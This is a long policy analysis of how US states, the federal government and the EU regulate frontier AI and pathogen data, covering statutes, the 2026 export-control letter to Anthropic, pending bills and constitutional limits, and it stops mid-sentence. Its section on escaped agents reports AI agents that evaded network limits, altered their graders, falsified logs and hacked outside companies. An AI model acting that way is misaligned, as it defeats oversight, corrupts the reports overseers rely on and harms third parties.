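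Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Before collecting data, a scientist would use a simple tool to decide which level the data belonged to. An institutional or regional committee would check that decision by a fixed deadline, and the board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. At the top two levels, approved researchers would send their software to a secure computing center and take away only results that the center had checked. Congress would pay to build this system so that small laboratories could afford to comply.

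Bloomfield and colleagues base much of this on the failings of earlier rules. They object that NIH has both funded research and supervised its risks, that its committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and that scientists have had little chance to appeal. They also want the board to write objective rules, such as ones that name virus families and amounts of data, so that two institutions reach the same answer. Such rules would be clearer than the "non-trivial" likelihood test in the July 2026 policy. But precise rules can become outdated, as the select agent list has, so the board would have to revise them often.

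Some evidence suggests that controlling data would make a difference. Two biological AI models performed worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left certain virus data out of the training. Some of the same researchers then trained one of the models further on viruses that infect people, and its performance improved. This also shows that anyone who has the data can undo the developers' precaution. Large amounts of data are already public, and the proposal would not restrict them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels need more testing, because some models can predict from a virus's genetic sequence alone how well it will grow.

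The influenza company would have to classify its data under this system even if it took no federal money, but the main controls would apply to what it did with the results. Unless the board could also forbid the experiment, the company could still make the altered virus, and a leak from its laboratory would be just as dangerous.

A law restricting data also raises a constitutional problem that a law on possessing anthrax does not. Scientists normally publish their data, and a government order that stops them could be a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens), which US courts rarely allow. Unlike scientists with grants, privately funded scientists have not agreed to any limits. The government would probably have a better case for restricting a few exceptionally dangerous data sets than for a broad permit system. Bloomfield and colleagues propose leaving most data unrestricted,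 but they do not work out which restrictions would survive in court.

One proposal would have NIH write the first version of the rules for its own grant recipients if Congress does not act quickly. Officials could then test the proposed levels and computing centers on real projects, but companies without NIH money could ignore the rules.

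## Using existing statutes to review frontier AI models

Congress has passed licensing laws for plague bacteria and experimental drugs, but none for frontier AI. Presidents who wanted to examine privately financed models have therefore relied on older laws about wartime production and foreign trade. In a 2024 memorandum, LawAI ranked existing laws by how useful they might be, though it doubted that they could support a full licensing regime. It put the Defense Production Act first, followed by export controls and emergency powers, and placed the select agent program near the bottom. Since then, the Trump administration has dropped the 2023 reporting duties based on the Defense Production Act and used export controls to take two leading models off the market for almost three weeks.

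### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry to make what the military needed. Later amendments widened the act's definition of "national defense" to cover many other emergencies. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

In October 2023 President Joe Biden relied on this power in Executive Order 14110. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

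The reporting duty under section 705 applied to companies that received no federal money, and it began before a model was finished. But it fell short of research review because officials could only require information and had no power to stop a training run. The penalty for willfully refusing to report is a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to worry an executive at a frontier developer, but the prison term would.

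Critics argued that the act concerns production and does not allow the government to restrict anything. LawAI found that argument weak but considered the 2023 order an unusual use of the act because it required reports indefinitely. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, and it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more skeptical. They describe the part of the act that contains section 705 as a "potpourri" of administrative provisions, and conclude that none of the act's powers covers forcing a company to hand over a model. Their argument is stronger against compulsory testing than against reporting, because a list of test results is much closer to what the government has traditionally collected. No court ruled on the question. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in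 office in January 2025, before Commerce had finished a rule requiring quarterly reports.

A president could go further under Title I of the act, which allows the government to put its own orders ahead of a company's other work and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". LawAI suggests that officials could in theory reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met safety requirements, or order the others to work on something less dangerous. This would come close to requiring a license to train a model. But no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its priority power to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict an industry.

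Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is less drastic and may be more practical. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to adopt common safety tests or even pause training together, though any developer could decline to join.

Most of the Defense Production Act is also close to expiring. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, then extended them to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law, moved the date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports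 that the president signed the law in early September.

As of early December, section 705 was days from expiring unless Congress acted again. A few provisions, including section 708, do not expire. A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the rest for five years and change some of the powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. A testing office would find it hard to hire staff or plan reviews under a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

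### Emergency powers and consumer protection

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or person. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act as the basis for a proposed rule that would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training an advanced model. LawAI suggests that a president could go further by requiring American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad.

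A developer could avoid that requirement by selling only to Americans, but it would lose a lot of business. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that covers model weights or a chatbot's answers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act does not allow a president to impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports. Courts would probably be skeptical if a president relied on the same word to create a licensing system for software.

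The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over purely domestic business. It can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and its settlements have required outside audits or the deletion of models built with improperly collected data. It can also demand confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But the FTC normally brings individual cases over harm to consumers. LawAI thought it unlikely that the agency would use these powers for anything like licensing, and the FTC has little basis to act on an experiment that never becomes a product.

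### How an export rule reaches a model inside the country

US export rules apply to software and technical information as well as goods, regardless of who paid to develop them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license for an item by putting it on its control list, or because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

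If BIS requires a license to export a new model, a San Francisco company that keeps the model on its own servers needs that license before it copies the weights to a computer in Paris. It may also need one before a French engineer in its San Francisco office can work with the weights, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". An engineer on an ordinary work visa counts as a foreign person, but a permanent resident does not.

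BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company without first writing a general rule. It does this by sending an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular transaction now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about selling certain chips to China and Russia.

Export rules are harder to apply to customers than to employees. A person in Paris who sends the model a question gets an answer but never receives the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of technology is a considerable stretch. BIS has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

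Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the deemed-export rule already leaves out compiled software, even though a skilled person can take it apart to learn how it works.

The government might do better to focus on the model's answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that export control rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information could be an export when it reached a foreign user. That would justify blocking certain answers, or perhaps the whole model if its filters did not work. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign users' remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers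 doubted existing law already covered it.

Export law has another gap for developers that publish their weights. It generally does not cover software that anyone can download without restriction, so a company that gives its model away may face fewer controls than one that charges for access. The Commerce Department added some unpublished weights to its control list in January 2025, just before Biden left office, but announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. When the government wanted to restrict a particular model in 2026, it had no general license requirement for model weights that it was prepared to enforce.

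### The June 2 order

The 2026 measures began with concern about hacking. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May, the White House was considering a system for examining such models before release. Ball and Frazier thought the president had no authority to make this compulsory, but they expected developers to agree to a short testing period because no developer would want the blame if a model it had withheld from testing later contributed to an attack.

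President Trump was due to sign an order in May at a ceremony with technology executives, but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, was reportedly among those who had objected. According to Lawfare, one concern was that voluntary review would become licensing. The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order does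 not cite a particular statute as authority for the framework, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The 30 days come before release to the partners, which may be well before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with the partners and no criteria for becoming a partner. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find a serious problem on the thirtieth day, so on paper, at least, the developer can go ahead with the release.

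### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public on June 9. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way around those safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, to access either model inside or outside the United States.

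Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so that night it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the letter did not forbid to use them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. According to Sacks, it could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the tester had found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other companies' public models could also find. The government's testing process might have helped settle the disagreement, but as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic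 AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out, agencies had not yet had time to set it up.

The letter's legal basis was also odd. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence work for a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to every foreign national. It did not explain what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent. It also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and that provision seems a better fit.

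The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, because he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining controls in time for Anthropic to restore the models on July 1. Fable returned with tighter safeguards that passed requests to a weaker model more often (Londoño, 2026, *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*). The government therefore influenced both the product and its release date.

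### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI is not publicly known to have received such a letter. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 but gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

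In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still could not establish which models the framework covers or who had been allowed to read it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

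### Voluntary testing or licensing

The government's argument that the system is voluntary relies mainly on the text of the order, which creates no duty or penalty. The June 12 letter did not contradict that text, because the order's disclaimer covers only the section on testing and another part preserves agencies' existing authority, including Commerce's power over exports. According to Sacks, the letter responded to one company's refusal to address one flaw.

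Several critics with very different politics think the distinction no longer matters. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letter was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

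Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes licensing AI but considers this arrangement worse. A licensing agency would have to work within limits set by Congress, publish its reasons and give companies a way to appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate privately, on the basis of evidence the government described to it only verbally. By contrast, an administration official quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) praised Lutnick for "fixing a problem".

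"Licensing" is literally accurate for Anthropic, which needed a license to serve foreign users and could not serve anyone else without risking a violation. No known rule prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, and the Pentagon was still trying to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. This very likely influenced the decision.

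However, two cases in one month are limited evidence of a lasting system. A developer with good lawyers might refuse the next request and challenge the letter in court. The secrecy since August makes it hard to know whether officials now approve every major release or seldom intervene.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs more than a plausible reading of a statute to claim power over a matter of vast importance. The Fifth Circuit applied this doctrine to the vaccine mandate for contractors. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old or rarely used provision, or when Congress has considered granting the power but has not done so.

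In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from banning evictions across much of the country during the pandemic. The agency had relied on a section of the Public Health Service Act that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. Government lawyers had considered using the same section to regulate recombinant DNA in 1976 and found it a poor fit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the phrase "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion for the first time and held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a little-known part of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

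A compulsory review of every frontier model before release would have many of the same features. It would determine when some of the world's most valuable companies could sell their main products, and none of the laws on LawAI's list mentions AI models. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would create such a power, but none has become law. Just Security predicts that courts would immediately block a permitting system without a plausible statutory basis. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path for federal regulation of models whose weights anyone can download.

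The doctrine threatens some measures more than others. Section 705 clearly allows the government to collect information, so a reporting duty like the one imposed in 2023 would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. Using Title I to decide who may buy AI chips would be much riskier, because it would turn a law for increasing production into a general control over an industry.

The June 12 letter falls between them. Congress plainly gave Commerce power over exports, and a restriction on one company's two models is much narrower than a national rule. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign policy, where Congress often means to give presidents wide discretion. But the letter took a product away from Americans as well as foreigners, and it used export law in a new way, for which the House apparently thought legislation was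 needed.

Getting a ruling could be difficult. The 2018 export law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, so a company would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Restoring access may also have left little for a court to decide in the June lawsuit. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge, because the government had only made a request. An informal system can therefore last longer than a formal one with the same legal weakness.

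Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the government would have a stronger case for restricting model weights, which control what a computer does but mean nothing to a human reader. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system. In older film censorship cases, those protections included a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, neither of which Anthropic had when it received the letter.

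### Release and research

All of the 2026 measures concerned who could use a model that a developer had already built. The table compares them with the 2023 reporting duty and counts permanent residents as American staff.

| | 2023 reporting duty | June 2 order | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Report to Commerce | No duty | No duty |
| Use by the developer's American staff | Report on the security of the weights | No duty | No duty |
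| Use by the developer's foreign staff | Report on the security of the weights | No duty | License required |
| Access for outside partners and customers | Report test results | Voluntary government access first | License required for foreign users |
| Power to stop the activity | None | None | Only for foreign access |

The earlier order gave officials information about training but no power to interrupt it. Under the later measures, officials had considerable influence over a model's release but almost no information about the development that preceded it. The June order allows developers to invite officials to assess an unfinished model but does not require them to.

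A review just before release cannot prevent accidents during testing. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. The June order's benchmark also measures only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model unusually good at designing biological viruses might not qualify as a covered frontier model.

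Commerce could in principle use export law to require a license before foreign employees worked on any model above a certain size, and grant it only if the company tested the model at set points during training. Many leading researchers are foreign nationals, so the requirement would affect most large projects. But Rozenshtein warns that even a control covering only model weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model, and would make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. A developer could also avoid the license requirement by assigning the same experiment to a team of American citizens.

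## Laws written for frontier AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws specifically for companies that develop the most capable AI models. These laws apply regardless of who pays for the work, so a developer cannot avoid them by turning down grants or government contracts. They require developers to assess their models' risks and disclose some of what they find. None requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

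### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill that would have made developers adopt safety plans before training their largest models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the act's text, which defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or has started training one on that scale. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

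Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It covers catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. To meet the definition, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

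The act covers some of what happens before a model's release. The framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risks of doing so, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. But the company sets its own risk thresholds, and the office has no power to reject the framework or halt the work.

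The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer fails to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few sales could therefore train a frontier model and ignore the act without risking this fine.

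Enforcement will depend heavily on reports from insiders. The act prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company. Unlike the False Claims Act, the act does not offer them a share of any penalty.

The California act bars cities in the state from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so none of them could regulate that risk the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a federal agency could override part of it through a purchasing term.

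### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same triggers as California's law and imposes similar duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write regulations.

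The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

One section of the RAISE Act looks more like a licensing law. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. After a hearing, a developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. But the statement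 does not have to describe the company's research, and the section sets no safety test for accepting it. The requirement resembles the registration part of the select agent program, without the inspections or the review of experiments.

The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. Its coverage is almost the reverse of that of a federal grant condition, which binds universities but not most companies. The act would not cover a university project that found a cheap way to strip a model's safeguards, even if the model came from a company that the act covers.

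### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum revenue, and its computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that took less computing to train but has similar capabilities. The law applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, even an American company that trained the model in the United States.

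The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, by demanding information, evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and imposing fines.

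A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act and includes risk checks during development. The act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if the model is not essential to something the company sells and does not affect people's rights. A developer might rely on that passage for a model that helps its staff design the next one, although the European Commission could argue that designing future products is essential to the business.

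| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation, for models on the EU market |
| Main duties | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Similar, plus a disclosure statement | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
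| Research before release | No approval; framework covers security of unreleased weights | Similar, but a large developer must have filed its statement | Mostly exempt |
| Internal use | Framework and regular risk summaries | Framework and regular risk summaries | Partly exempt |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

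Suppose a large developer starts a training run in February 2027, lets its engineers use the finished model in June and sells it worldwide in October. In February it must already have a safety framework for California and a disclosure statement for New York, and it must soon tell the European Commission that it expects to cross the European threshold. Over the summer it sends the two states summaries of any assessments of the risks from its engineers' use of the model. By October it must publish its main findings for the states and have its European paperwork ready. Officials would know about the model well before customers did, but the company would never have to wait for anyone's approval.

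### What the fines would cost

For a company with OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the calculation is:

- European Union: 3 percent × $50 billion = $1.5 billion;
- California: $1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.002 percent of revenue;
- New York, for a repeat violation: $3 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.006 percent of revenue.

The company would earn $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in less than 11 minutes. It would earn $1.5 billion, the largest European fine, in about 11 days. California would have to win the maximum penalty for 1,500 violations to match that fine. New York's daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement would total $365,000 after a year.

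The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, and a company could appeal to the EU's courts. But a fine that rises with turnover stays meaningful as a developer grows, unlike a fixed sum. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, which could cost the company more than either kind of fine. The state laws rely more on damage to a developer's reputation. A court finding that a developer had misled the public about catastrophic risk could worry its customers, and also its investors if it was preparing an IPO.

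### Agents that escaped during testing

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and hacking tests got around network restrictions, altered the software that was grading them and falsified their activity logs. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

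These events tested the new laws on the kind of work that research review is meant to cover. California's law was already in force, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Breaking into another company qualifies by itself only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale, and losing control of a model qualifies only if someone is hurt or killed. The OpenAI case probably fits better under a third heading, for models that deceive their developer to defeat its monitoring, because the tests were designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. Anthropic's cases might not qualify at all if its models did not deceive anyone.

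The public may never learn whether either company filed a report, because the law, as reproduced in AGORA, exempts these reports from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. The argument is strong for an unreleased model, since the act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to attack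 real companies.

The Commission has a better argument if the company was already selling the model in Europe or later began to. The duty to assess systemic risks includes risks that come from a model's development, so the company could not ignore what it had learned from an escape. The Commission could examine whether the company had investigated properly and fixed the problem, without claiming authority over the original test. It could not do this for a model that never went on sale. OpenAI might also object that the escapes it disclosed took place before August 2, when the Commission's power to impose fines began.

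Other European laws still apply to exempt research, including national laws against hacking. But hacking laws usually require intent, and no person directed the agents' individual steps. The exemption makes sense for a university group that would otherwise have to consult lawyers before each experiment, but it can also exempt a frontier developer's model when the company knows least about what the model might do.

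### Three bills in Congress

Proposals in Congress moved toward stronger controls in mid-2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It called for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

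After the escapes, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government rather than by AI companies. It also asked for independent evaluations both before developers used models internally and before they released them, and for Congress to leave states free to go further.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two newer proposals would go beyond it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

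| | What it would review | What it could stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models, through government-run evaluation rules | Models the regulator finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | Any covered release without approval | Approval comes at release |
| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models, with government evaluators inside companies | Dangerous models and overly rapid growth in capabilities | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

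The MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary license because a developer would need approval before selling a model. The FRONTIER Act differs mainly in what would happen if the regulator did nothing. It would give the regulator only a power to block, so a model could go on sale while an understaffed office was still studying it. Congress could compromise by giving the regulator a deadline for objections, as it did for drug trials.

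The SAFE AI Act would come closest to reviewing research itself. Evaluators inside a company could see an experiment before it led to a product, and a limit on capability growth could affect what the company trained next. The Act would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. A company like Hugging Face could then claim damages if an escaped model harmed it, even if no regulator had foreseen the danger.

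None of the three proposals had become law by early December. Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases even harder to stop.

### Licensing a model or keeping research secret

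A clear federal statute would largely avoid the major questions doctrine, but it could still violate the Constitution. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) analyze two policies that Congress might consider. The first would require a license to train a model, release its weights or let customers use it. The second would classify certain AI research as secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept the licensing requirement much more readily.

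The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train models, because people write, read and discuss this code. Mark and Scher rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government license to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. Federal judges ruled in his favor in the 1990s. But the appeals court distinguished source code, which people can read, from code that only instructs a machine, and its decision does not bind later courts.

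Like LawAI, Mark and Scher see model weights as instructions to a machine, and they doubt that weights count as speech. But they think the First Amendment protects what people write with a model, so a developer could argue that restricting the weights also restricts protected speech. The developer could also cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, though neither is speech. Courts have nevertheless upheld many rules aimed at what software does, and one court let a prosecution proceed over the export of software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

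Classifying research would be much harder to defend, because stopping scientists from publishing their own findings is a classic prior restraint. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers and lost because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

The government did win once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Mark and Scher pointed out in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown destructive power that the government could use as evidence. The escapes of 2026 would help the government's case a little, but they would not prove that publishing a particular training method was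 sure to cause a disaster.

A court would apply an easier test to a license, even if it decided that models were a form of speech. The law would have to provide the quick decision and judicial review that the film censorship cases required, along with clear standards for approval, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The outcome might depend on what the safety tests measured. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer looks like regulation of conduct. Testing whether it explains how to make a pathogen involves the content of its answers, so a court might demand a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule.

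In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld, on national security grounds, a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. It did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that biological weapons would fit this precedent well but that some judges might find the loss of control over AI too speculative.

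On this reasoning, requiring a license to begin a large training run may be easier to defend in court than requiring one to publish the resulting weights. A training license would control how a company used its computers and would not stop anyone from discussing the methods. Requiring approval at release would affect speech more directly.

Disclosure laws raise a different problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could make a similar argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, which should help California defend the law.

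### Hearings, deadlines and public comment

A regulator must also treat license holders fairly. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. An AI company could likewise expect notice and a hearing before the government revoked its permission to operate a model.

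The rule has exceptions for emergencies. In 1908 the Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food before its owner had a hearing. Mark and Scher think judges would probably let a regulator shut down an imminently dangerous model on the same basis.

The point at which a company first acquires a right that the government must respect is less clear. A developer without a license has no obvious right to train a model, but it may already have spent large sums preparing to do so. Mark and Scher advise setting out the approval stages as early as a model's planning and making licenses expire unless the developer renews them. A company might also demand compensation if the government blocked a finished model, but Mark and Scher leave that issue aside.

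Ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for any of this. Under the timetable that Mark and Scher describe, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually has up to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. The calculation is:

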